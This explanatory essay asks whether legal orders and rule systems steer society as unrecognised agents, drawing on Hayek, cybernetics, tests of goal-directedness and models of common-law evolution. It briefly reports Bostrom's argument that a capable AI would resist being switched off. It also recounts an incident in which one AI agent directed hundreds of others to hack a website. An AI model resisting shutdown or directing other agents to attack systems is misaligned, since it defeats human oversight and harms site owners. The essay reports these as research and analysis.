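# Could society already be steered by a rule system that no one recognises as an intelligent agent?

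## The claim that a machine without a will may already rule

General rules direct much of what people do. Statutes determine who owes what to whom, prices move goods and workers around, and formulas determine who gets a welfare payment. Scattered writing in law, economics and artificial intelligence (AI) explores the possibility that some systems of rules work as machines in their own right, pushing society in directions that nobody chose. Most people regard such rules as tools and assume that somebody is in charge of them. They may overlook the machine because it has no body, feelings or plans.

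Federico Sosa Valle, a lawyer with a master's degree in economics and political science, makes the boldest version of this claim in an essay for the group blog Notes on Liberty. He argues that a legal order fits the description of an automaton that is more intelligent than we are and already rules part of our lives. His argument is about ordinary law applied by ordinary judges and does not depend on courts using software.

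### From the algorithm to the legal order

Sosa Valle begins with the algorithm, a finite list of exact instructions that leads from an input to a result, such as the school method of long division. He calls an algorithm an abstract machine, meaning a set of rules that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from whatever carries it out. For example, traffic lights that give each road thirty seconds in turn are a physical device. If the power failed, a police officer with a watch could follow the same rule, and drivers would still be passing through the same abstract machine.

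General laws, he continues, resemble algorithms. A general law attaches a consequence to a type of situation rather than to a named person, and a judge who has established the facts derives the outcome from the law. In this respect law is a rule-based system, meaning that outcomes follow from general rules, whether people or computers apply them. A library's scale of fines is another example, since a librarian and a database would calculate the same fine.

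Sosa Valle concludes that the legal order is an intelligent machine because it adapts, unlike a scale of fines, which stays the same until someone rewrites it. In his view, this sounds absurd because people expect an intelligent ruler to be a conscious being with a will, and since the law is not, they never consider it.

Sosa Valle (2008), in *El concepto hayekiano de orden espontáneo*, offers material for an argument that this intelligence is superior to ours. The article studies spontaneous order, the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for a pattern that arises from many people following rules and that no one designed. Sosa Valle argues that every observer of a social order stands inside it, so each person knows a small part well and the whole only in outline. The order is therefore more complex than any of the minds in it. It also corrects itself through negative feedback, in which a departure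 from some state triggers a change that reduces the departure. People revise their plans as new prices, rules and customs appear, and their revisions give everyone else new information.

Sosa Valle also follows Hayek in rejecting the view, which Hayek traced to Descartes, that the mind stands outside nature and society. Hayek thought the mind and social institutions came from the same process of evolution, and Sosa Valle reads him as hinting that the mind is itself a spontaneous order. Anyone who accepts this will find it less strange to call a legal order intelligent, because on this view minds have no special ingredient that the law lacks.

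In the 2008 article, Sosa Valle argues that an order can be spontaneous even if every rule in it came from a legislature, because legislators are inside the order too and cannot know all the circumstances on which the results will depend. This is a reply to the obvious objection that legislators rule because they write the laws. The point about foresight is fair, but it makes the thesis harder to test, since no amount of deliberate law-making would now count against it.

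Other steps in the argument are weaker than they look. Laws resemble algorithms only partly, because a law that demands "reasonable care" leaves much to the judgment of the person applying it, while long division leaves nothing. Adaptation does not establish intelligence either. A footpath across a lawn shifts when people start walking to a different door, but nobody considers the path intelligent. The law may adapt only because judges, litigants and politicians each pursue their own ends. In that case the intelligence is theirs, and it is unclear how much belongs to the legal order itself. Finally, the explanation of why people fail to notice the machine shows only why they would fail to notice one if it existed, and it would apply equally well to a made-up hidden ruler.

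In the 2008 article, Sosa Valle distinguishes spontaneous orders from created ones such as firms, governments and armies, which run on specific commands from an identifiable authority and have a definite purpose. A spontaneous order has no such purpose, so by his own account the ruler he proposes is not trying to achieve anything, unlike the ruling machines most people have heard of.

### Machines with aims of their own

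The best-known of those machines comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

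Calling a machine docile implies that it could disobey. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger of a machine that plans competently toward the wrong goal. He argued that a very capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, because both help it achieve that goal. Such a system might soon gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

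This section distinguishes agency, will and consciousness. An agent is a system whose behaviour is best explained by goals, and which would act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a cat scratches at the door because someone always opens it, and will give up if the door stays shut for long enough. To have a will, a system must also have aims of its own that it represents and plans for, as opposed to effects that its rules merely produce. Someone who saves each month for a house has a will. Consciousness is having experiences, such as the ache of a bad tooth, which stops under general anaesthetic although the tooth is no better.

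Sosa Valle's phrase "conscious being with a will" combines two separate properties, consciousness and having aims. Bostrom's argument requires a machine with aims and plans, but it doesn't depend on whether the machine feels anything. His readers therefore already don't expect consciousness, yet most of them would still overlook a legal order because they are looking for something that plans. Showing that the law feels nothing therefore settles very little. The important difference between Bostrom's machine and a legal order is whether the system has aims.

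### The governing machine of 1948

Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book came out. His review was subtitled "towards the governing machine". In the book, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle was a Dominican friar and philosopher with training in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a polemic against digital control, reprints his article in full.

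Dubarle started from existing devices and ones that seemed feasible. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot would probably be a moment later, even though the pilot knew he was under fire. A chess machine that could beat the average player seemed within reach. Dubarle then imagined a machine that would gather data on production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and compute the most probable course of events under each available policy. He treated government as a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every part of the game. Everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would create this choice just by playing well, "without outside violence".

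Dubarle then explained why it might fail. Human affairs are games whose rules change as people react to the results so far, as opinion pollsters had just learned from Harry Truman's unexpected election victory. As far as he could judge, the forecasts would be stable under only two conditions. Either most players remained unaware enough of what was going on, and informed players exploited this, or people willingly handed the game to a few privileged leaders. In the first case, people's failure to recognise the machine would help keep it working.

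Dubarle's alarm did not last long. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, recounts that by September 1950 Dubarle was writing in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think. Triclot also finds a practical origin for the idea. Louis Couffignal, who led the French effort to build a large calculator, modelled his machine on an office of human clerks and called its design a problem in the scientific organisation of work. In France, then, the governing machine was modelled on an office from the start. Couffignal's machine came to nothing, and the programme ended in 1952.

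Wiener answered Dubarle in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954 edition) that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He thought the more immediate danger was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over the rest, or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* opens with a short version of this answer, in which the danger comes from "what man makes of it". Triclot's *Has the cyber-world become a reality?* goes further and lists "governing machines are an illusion" among Wiener's axioms.

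That summary is too simple, because a few pages after the reply Wiener warned that a machine able to learn need not decide as its owners would have, and that people who hand it their responsibility will find it coming back to them. He then extended the word "machine" to organisations that use people as cogs and levers, such as bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations, and wrote that "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood". This is essentially the idea of an abstract machine, though not under that name, decades before Sosa Valle applied it to law. There is also a line of descent through Hayek, who drew on cybernetics for his notion of negative feedback, as Lewis's *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice* (2016) relates.

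### Steering, agency and recognition

Sosa Valle's conclusion contains three claims: that the legal order steers society, that it is an agent, and that people have failed to recognise it. He does not use the word "agent", but his description of an automaton that rules by superior intelligence suggests one. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room, but everybody knows that it does, and nobody needs to credit it with goals. A mouse behind the skirting board is an agent that may go unrecognised for months without steering anything.

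Steering means pushing a state of affairs in one direction, or holding it in place, despite disturbances. A wall influences where people walk, but it does not steer them in this sense. To show that a legal order steers, one would have to name the controlled variable, the quantity that a steering system holds steady or moves towards a set value. One would then have to find occasions when something knocked that quantity off course and it came back, and give grounds for thinking that the rules brought it back. Two towns that suffer the same shock under different rules would make a useful comparison. If both recover in the same way, the rules probably did not cause the recovery.

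Agency requires more than applying rules. If a penalty starts to encourage the conduct it was supposed to deter, an agent will change course, while a system that merely applies its rules will keep imposing the penalty. Legal orders do sometimes change course, but often because a minister read a report and asked for a repeal, in which case the minister's goals explain the change. Evidence that the legal order itself is an agent would be a pattern of such corrections that the aims of the people involved do not explain equally well. A will would also require a representation of the aim somewhere in the system, and plans that depend on it.

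The claim about recognition concerns people's beliefs, so the evidence has to come from people. Governments publish their laws, but the combined effect of the rules could go unnoticed. To establish that it has, one would compare what judges, officials and the public believe about the source of some outcome with its actual source. The comparison only makes sense once there is good evidence of steering, since nobody can fail to recognise something that is not there. The failure cannot be total, because Wiener and Sosa Valle both wrote about it. The journalist John Naughton has said something similar about corporations in *We already know what it’s like to live under Artificial Intelligences*.

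Dubarle's argument suggests a way to connect the evidence on recognition with the evidence on steering. If a system's control depends on people being unaware of it, telling them how it works should change the outcome. If they learn all about it and the outcome stays the same, the control did not depend on their ignorance, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm even when everyone can see it.

None of this decides whether such rule would be bad. Sosa Valle thinks that people are better off under it. His 2008 article suggests a possible reason, which is that the rules are the same for every member, serve no particular person's purpose, and produce an order in which as many individual plans as possible fit together. Others dread much the same idea. Dubarle feared a world-city that would deliver statistical happiness to the masses and be worse than hell for anyone who saw clearly. When the historian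 of technology George Dyson suggested around New Year 2019 that AI may already control us, a news site ran the story under the headline *Humanity’s Time is Up* (2019) and described the message as "hope-crushing". Part of the disagreement is over the absence of anyone in charge. Sosa Valle can take comfort in it because a ruler with no purposes has no favourites, while Wiener, who worried about people throwing off responsibility for their decisions, would fear it.

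## How to test whether something steers, and whether it is an agent

Engineers and psychologists can test whether a system controls something without making assumptions about its goals. Tests for agency are newer and more disputed, and researchers have mostly tried them on small simulated worlds rather than on systems as large as a legal order.

### Finding the quantity that a system controls

A thermostat compares the temperature its sensor reads with a value someone has set, say 20 degrees. When the reading falls below 20, the thermostat switches on the heating, which warms the room and closes the gap that triggered it. This is negative feedback. If someone opens a window in January, the heating runs longer and the room stays near 20, although nothing in the thermostat represents windows.

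William Powers, a control engineer who had worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War, applied the same idea to living things. The Psychologist illustrates it with blood sugar. When a sugary meal disturbs the glucose level, the body works to undo the change rather than giving a fixed response to a stimulus. In a text published by IAPCT (2022), the association devoted to his theory, Powers insisted that control systems control their input and let their output vary. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on and off all day to keep its sensor's reading nearly constant. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the room will go cold while the reading stays on target. Similarly, a government that steers by a statistic can keep the figure on target while the conditions it is meant to measure get worse.

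*To Mix or Not To Mix*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, describes Powers's test for a controlled variable. The investigator guesses which quantity the system controls, disturbs that quantity repeatedly and watches what the system does. If the system removes the effect of the disturbance, the investigator keeps the guess. If it does not, the guess was wrong and the investigator tries another. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honeybees, points out that watching alone is not enough, since a quantity may be steady only because nothing has disturbed it.

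The investigator also needs an estimate of what the disturbance would have done unopposed. Suppose similar rooms suggest that an open window should cool a room by six degrees overnight, but the temperature drops by only half a degree. Something has cancelled eleven-twelfths of the expected cooling. It might be the thermostat or thick stone walls, so the investigator turns the thermostat off and leaves the window open again. If the room now loses six degrees, the thermostat was responsible. Cancelling eleven-twelfths is strong control and cancelling one-twelfth is hardly any, but there is no natural cut-off in between. Principia Cybernetica Web makes the same point about Powers's scheme, in which cases of control differ only in the size of the quantities involved.

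Something steers an outcome if it adjusts to changing conditions in a way that keeps the outcome near a target. A drought can ruin a harvest, but it doesn't get worse because farmers dig wells and yields recover. The farmers do steer, because they pump more water the drier it gets. Many claims that some system rules us show only that it has an effect, as the drought does. A fixed licence fee for fishing boats reduces the catch, but the fee stays the same even if disease kills half the fish. If a formula instead sets a quota each year from a count of the fish, a bad year lowers the quota and gives the stock a chance to recover. That formula steers, if it works, even if nobody at the fisheries office cares about fish any more.

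People are bad at seeing what someone else is controlling. In *Control blindness* (2017), Willett, Marken and colleagues filmed two people drawing on a whiteboard with pens looped through opposite ends of a knotted rubber band. One moved his pen as he liked, while the other had been privately told to keep the knot over a dot, so she had to answer each pull with an equal and opposite one. The researchers showed the 32-second video to 102 visitors at university open days, and none of them could say what she had been told to do. Wrong answers across the studies included drawing a map of Crete, a horse, and two kangaroos boxing. In an online sample of 203 people who had never seen the demonstration, 13 per cent got it right. Directing people's attention made little difference. Five of the 40 people asked to watch the knot found the answer, compared with four of the 39 asked to watch the pen.

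A knot that stays still gives viewers little to notice, while the pen that keeps it there leaves an interesting scribble. A steering system could plausibly go unrecognised in the same way, because when it succeeds, nothing seems to happen. But these viewers already knew that a person was following an instruction, and missed only which one. Overlooking the whole system would be a bigger failure, which the study did not test for.

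### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may credit something with goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. The most relevant alternative here is the physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics.

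Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, whereas Newton's laws predict it. Saying that a game-playing computer wants to win is simple and predicts a great deal, while a mechanical description of a Go program would be an enormous list of numbers. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same things.

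Orseau and his co-authors turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. Each description assigns a probability to the behaviour that the observer saw, and Bayes' rule then gives the odds:

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

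The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the behaviour. On the right, the likelihood ratio measures how much better one description predicted the behaviour than the other, and the prior odds are the odds the observer assigned beforehand.

Suppose a town's parking charges change every month and nobody will explain why. One hypothesis is that they follow a fixed seasonal table, with occasional mistakes. Another is that something sets them to keep one space in ten free. If the past year's charges have a probability of 0.008 under the goal hypothesis and 0.001 under the table hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 8. A sceptic who started with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the goal hypothesis ends at 8 × 1/4 = 2, or 2 to 1 in favour, a probability of 67 per cent. Someone who started at even odds ends at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. They still disagree after seeing the same charges, but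 more evidence of the same kind would bring their probabilities closer.

Orseau and colleagues tried this, with even prior odds, on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The test still classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have done, because reaching it at all was hard. It classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although a casual observer might say that it "wants to avoid walls".

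In this simulator the experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves, so a test that classifies the triangle as an agent may be detecting the experimenter's agency. The same doubt applies to a legal order, where the apparent agent may be the minister who asks for a repeal.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method of this kind considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for stopping the flow, and assuming that the rock has this goal would predict its behaviour very well. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become fussier. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing what to do in each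 situation) if its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. It goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, the two chances swap. A mouse that wants cheese will start trying to go left once it has had enough trials to notice the change, while a mouse that goes right out of habit will keep trying to go right.

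Psychologists have long used a similar method on animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, that is evidence that it had a goal, whereas if it keeps going there, that is evidence of a habit. An office that keeps collecting a form that nobody reads any more is similarly behaving as if from habit.

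A thermostat controls temperature, but it fails this test and so is not an agent. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Its designers, however, would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think that simple systems often owe much of their apparent purpose to such a process.

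The fishing quota works the same way. If lower quotas started driving crews into poaching, so that each cut left fewer fish, the formula would go on cutting. Officials who wanted to save the fish would rewrite it. The formula alone is not an agent, and the formula together with its officials may be. This sharpens the earlier doubt about Sosa Valle's intelligent legal order, because the more people one has to include to get the adaptation, the less remains for the rules to explain. (Whether an organisation can have goals that its members lack is a separate question, about corporations and states.)

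### Measuring how goal-directed something is

Agency seems to come in degrees, so a yes or no may be too crude. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better a goal predicts its choices than pure chance does. For each level of competence, they take the most random behaviour that would still achieve that level, and then keep whichever version predicts best. The score is the average of

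ln(probability the goal model gave to the actual choice) − ln(1 / number of options)

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right and heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best goal model also gives that choice a probability of 80 per cent, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. A system scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect.

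In one of their experiments, they enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to four and measured agents that played perfectly each time. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. The same problem affects claims about society. Keeping society in order is a very large target that almost any lasting legal system will have hit, so hitting it is poor evidence of a goal. Keeping the price of bread within five per cent of last year's would be much better evidence.

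A low score could also mean that the system is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a system achieves with what its own abilities allow:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A model's score can show how fully it uses its skills to pursue a goal, separately from how skilled it is. If random stacking gives a tower of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's skills would give 18, and the model builds one of 17, it scores two-thirds. A spring 2025 study tested eight language models on tasks with toy blocks, and most scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times. Those models are long out of date, but the distinction between lacking skill and lacking a goal is useful for assessing public bodies, many of which pursue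 their goals clumsily.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model finding its way through grid mazes. Its behaviour looked largely goal-directed, though it had quirks, such as picking up a key in 17 per cent of runs where the maze had no door. They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the position of the goal, and plans several steps long. They conclude that you can't tell from behaviour alone how a system represents and pursues its objectives.

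That kind of evidence comes closest to showing a will, but it is harder to know where to look for it inside a legal order. Cabinet papers and committee minutes contain aims and plans, but these are the ministers' and committees' own unless someone shows that they belong to the legal order itself.

A system's goals may not belong to the people behind it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking a website. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them the goal. None of the scores above is a finished test. The same paper treats a precise mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as work still to do, and *Active Inference* (2026) argues that AI researchers define an agent too loosely, as anything that runs independently and pursues goals.

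### Selection

Selection can produce results that look purposeful without feedback control or a planner. Some variants last longer than others, and results improve by some measure as a consequence. For example, bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the drug kills the susceptible ones, and the few that happened to be resistant multiply.

Suppose a town has a thousand small lenders. Half of them demand collateral, half don't, and none ever changes its policy. Every year, 10 per cent of the lenders that demand collateral go out of business, as do 30 per cent of those that don't. After five years, about 295 of the first group and 84 of the second are left, so the share that demands collateral has risen from 50 to 78 per cent. No lender learned anything, though a visitor might think they had learned from experience. The trade had no target value for collateral and no mechanism to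 compare itself with one, and nobody looked ahead.

Telling selection from learning requires following individual lenders to see whether they change what they do (learning) or whether the group's membership changes (selection). In practice the two mix, because new lenders copy the ones that are still in business. Selection can only spread practices that some lender has already thought of, such as requiring collateral, whereas a planner could devise new ones. Selection also "improves" lenders only in the sense that they last longer, so a lender that survives by trapping its customers in debt counts as improved.

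The definition in *Discovering Agents* handles selection poorly. If requiring collateral had ruined lenders, a different set of lenders would have survived, so the trade as a whole, together with the process that shaped it, "would have acted differently". A generous reading of the definition would therefore make natural selection an agent. A better test would also require that goals be the best explanation of the behaviour. The lending trade doesn't meet this requirement, because failure rates fully explain the lenders' behaviour and assuming a goal would not improve the prediction.

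### Objections to the tests

Any behaviour can be made to fit some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. A goal of total indifference fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the goal must concern outcomes in the world and leave out the system's own actions, which rules out goals such as "to do exactly what it did". One can also penalise complicated goals. For social systems, the best protection is probably to write the goal down first and then test it on years or places that were not used to choose it.

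Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) question such tests in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask whether a mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. One can swap the cheese and see, but there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested. They add that the calculations become unmanageable once several agents respond to one another, which would make it hard to test a society of millions. They conclude that goal-directedness is not objective and that a score only measures how well a model fits a system. The tests are still useful if most of this is right, because they can show whether a goal predicts a court's decisions better than the text of the statute does, even if no one can ever state the goal exactly.

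Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on the observer's choices, above all about where the system ends and which changes count as adaptation. A legal order revises itself constantly if it includes the legislature, but may hardly change if it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this, since their results depend on which variables the investigator puts into the model. Agency can still be tested for, just as speed can be measured even though it depends on a frame of reference. The investigator can choose a boundary that helps prediction, fix it before looking at the results, and then try others. If the law counts as an agent only when parliament is inside the boundary, that result helps show where the agency lies.

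The most damaging objection to the causal tests is that they need experiments no one will run on a society, such as abolishing contract law in half a country's towns. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score can't be computed from observation alone, and the other causal tests have the same limit. Sometimes a law takes effect in one region a year before the next, which allows a comparison, but the regions will also differ in other ways. Where the rules exist as software, an investigator can run the code on invented cases. Evidence that a social system steers will be easier to find than evidence that it is an agent, because disturbances happen without an experimenter, while changes in the effects of a system's actions are much rarer.

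### Five questions to put to each case

1. Does it hold something steady against disturbance? This is Powers's test. A system that fails it may have influence, but it does not steer.

2. Does it revise its rules in the light of results? A thermostat changes what it does and never how it decides, so it does not. It also matters who makes the revision, since a formula that officials rewrite every spring has not learned anything by itself.

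3. Does it model the future and plan? This is the question about will, and one can sometimes answer it from outside. In a simulation in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the experimenters changed which diseases were present in a population and watched how a doctor's treatments shifted. From the shifts alone they could work out which disease caused which, as the doctor's choices implied. A system that responds well to many changes it has never met before probably has such a model. One that responds only after the damage is done may be running on feedback or selection.

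4. Does it resist being changed? Being hard to change is not enough, because a boulder is hard to move and does nothing about it. Powers's test helps here if one treats the system's own rules as the suspected controlled variable. Someone amends them, and the investigator watches whether anything works to restore the old version, and whether it works harder when the reformers do.

5. Can people stop it, and do they? Somebody may have the legal power to switch a system off and lack the knowledge, or have both and find that too many people depend on it. There are also systems that a single official could end in an afternoon and that run for decades, because nobody has noticed what they do or because most people are content with it.

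## The common law as a self-adjusting system of rules

The common law is law that judges make by deciding disputes. Each decision by a higher court sets a precedent, which later courts normally have to follow. The method began in England and spread to the United States, and in both countries much of the law on contracts, property and accidents still comes from judges. The common law is probably the best candidate for Sosa Valle's automaton, because it keeps changing and nobody is in charge of all of it.

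### Hayek's judge

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, calls spontaneous orders "grown" and created ones, such as armies, "made". A crystal is also grown. Nobody can build one atom by atom, but a chemist can create the conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves. She can predict the crystal's general shape, though not where each atom will end up. Lawmakers can similarly influence the general character of a society by changing its rules, but they have little control over the details.

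In the first volume, published in 1973, Hayek argues that law is older than legislation. People followed rules long before they could put them into words, and even now nobody has written down everything that counts as fair play. Ancient lawgivers such as Hammurabi and Solon meant to record the law, not to invent it. In his view, useful rules spread through selection among whole groups. Groups that happened to have such rules did better than their neighbours, even if no member knew why the rules worked. He supports this with legal history and studies of territorial animals, which do suggest that rules can exist before anyone states them, but are weaker evidence that groups with better rules displaced the rest.

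In Hayek's account, a judge's job is to repair an order that she did not design. Suppose a miller has always delivered a baker's flour before dawn, but one week he brings it at noon, and their agreement doesn't mention a delivery time. The judge finds out what people in the trade count on, rather than considering which hour would be best for the town or what the government would prefer. If they count on delivery before dawn, the miller pays for the lost bread, and other bakers and millers now know what to expect.

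A judge can't protect every expectation. A baker may expect a regular customer to keep coming, but he has no claim against her if she finds a cheaper shop. Hayek thinks that some such disappointment is necessary. If everyone had to keep doing what others expected, a bad harvest would make some of those actions impossible, and each failure would cause others. The judge should therefore protect the expectations that help people's plans succeed overall.

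When no custom applies, the judge needs a new rule, which must fit the existing ones and prevent the same conflict from happening again. Hayek calls such a judge "an organ of that order" and adds that she need not understand the order she is maintaining.

### What Hayek took from cybernetics

The common law looks like a control loop. A dispute reveals that two people's expectations conflict, a ruling settles which one counts, and similar disputes should then become less common. Hayek took his notion of negative feedback from cybernetics, so one might expect him to have applied it to the common law.

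Hayek came close to describing the rules themselves as a self-adjusting system. In his preface, he calls cybernetics a science of self-organising systems and explains that it persuaded him to write "system" and "information" instead of "order" and "knowledge". But he applies negative feedback to markets, and Oliva finds in *The Road to Servomechanisms* that he never applied it to the evolution of the rules. According to Oliva, this is probably because Hayek had learned from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy that feedback explains how a fixed structure keeps something steady, but not how the structure changes.

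Hayek's theory therefore has two parts. In the first, people adjust to one another under a given set of rules, which is feedback. In the second, the rules themselves change through custom, judges' repairs, and the success or failure of whole groups. The claim that the common law corrects itself belongs to the second part, so cybernetics supports it less than Hayek's vocabulary suggests, and a separate mechanism is needed to explain it.

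### Selection without wise judges

The American legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1973 that common-law rules tend to be efficient, meaning that they lead people to act in ways that maximise total benefit. According to Rubin's *Judge Made Law* (1998), Posner thought this happens because judges gain satisfaction from efficient decisions. Rubin reports Gillian Hadfield's objection that judges see only a biased sample of possible disputes, because the existing rules affect which ones arise. Peter Aranson objected that a judge looking for the efficient rule would need to do the same calculations as a central planner.

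Two papers from 1977, Paul Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* and George Priest's *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules*, avoided these objections. They argued that the law could become more efficient even if judges neither wanted efficiency nor recognised it. Rules would be selected before a case reached a judge, when people decided whether to settle or go to court.

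Let J be the amount at stake, Pp the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, and Pd the defendant's estimate of the same chance. If they go to trial, she expects to gain Pp × J minus her legal costs. He expects to lose Pd × J plus his. Any payment between those two amounts would suit both of them better than a trial. There is no such payment when

(Pp − Pd) × J > both sides' legal costs

Suppose she puts her chance of winning at 60 per cent, he puts it at 50 per cent, and a trial would cost each of them $4,000. If $50,000 is at stake, she expects to gain $26,000 from a trial and he expects to lose $29,000, so they can settle for an amount in between. If $100,000 is at stake, she expects to gain $56,000 and he expects to lose only $54,000, so no payment suits both and they go to court.

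Inefficient rules raise the amount at stake in disputes. For example, suppose the law makes farmers bear the loss when trains kill their cattle, although the railway could prevent most of the deaths with a cheap fence. The railway has little reason to build the fence, so the losses continue. Inefficient rules should therefore reach the courts more often than efficient ones.

If bad rules came to court more often than good ones, the law would improve even if judges decided cases by tossing coins. Suppose that 20 per cent of bad rules and 5 per cent of good ones come to court each year, and judges overturn half of each, replacing bad rules with good ones and good rules with bad ones. Each year, 10 per cent of the bad rules become good and 2.5 per cent of the good rules become bad. If half the rules are good to begin with, about 54 per cent are good after one year, 65 per cent after five and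 72 per cent after ten. The share settles at 80 per cent, where the number of bad rules becoming good each year (10 per cent of 20) equals the number of good rules becoming bad (2.5 per cent of 80).

If a legislature passed a batch of bad laws and cut the share of good rules to 60 per cent, the share would climb back towards 80. This imaginary legal system would be steering without any of its judges knowing it. It would also be fairly robust to judges' bias. Bad rules come to court four times as often as good ones, so judges would have to overturn the good rules they hear at four times the rate of the bad ones to bring the share down to half.

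The example optimistically assumes that whatever replaces a bad rule will be good. If only one in five new rules is good, regardless of what it replaces, the share of good rules settles at 50 per cent. There are often many ways to get a rule wrong, so this could be a serious problem.

Another problem is that J measures what the people in court have at stake, and others may have more at stake. An insurance company that expects thousands of similar claims will pay a lot for a favourable precedent, while an injured customer cares mainly about her own compensation. Rubin, in *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982), discusses how law can move in favour of parties with a stake in it, whether or not that is efficient. Landes and Posner, in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, concluded that writers on this subject had overstated the tendency towards efficiency. Zywicki, in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency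 in the Common Law* (2003), objects that these models cover only litigants' demand for new rules, and he examines the conditions under which judges supply them.

### Judges with biases

Judges rarely overturn a precedent. More often they distinguish it, which means they accept the old rule but add a new circumstance that can change the result. Gennaioli and Shleifer modelled this process with judges who favour one side in *The Evolution of Common Law* (2006).

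Their example is a dog that bites someone while off its leash. The dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place are each measured from 0 to 1, and ideally the owner should pay whenever the two add up to at least 1. But only aggressiveness comes up in the first case, so the judge can set a threshold only for that. If she sets it at one half, the rule gets a quarter of all cases wrong, because it excuses the owner of a fairly placid dog in a crowded playground and punishes the owner of a fierce one in an empty forest.

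A later judge can take location into account by setting one threshold of crowdedness for placid dogs and another for fierce ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best thresholds in the model are three-quarters for placid dogs and one-quarter for fierce ones, which cut the error rate from 25 to 12.5 per cent. If the judge is biased and minds wrongly blaming an owner twice as much as wrongly excusing one, he still cuts the error rate to about 14 per cent, but four-fifths of the remaining mistakes favour owners. A judge who minds only mistakes against owners leaves the rate at 25 per cent, and every mistake favours owners.

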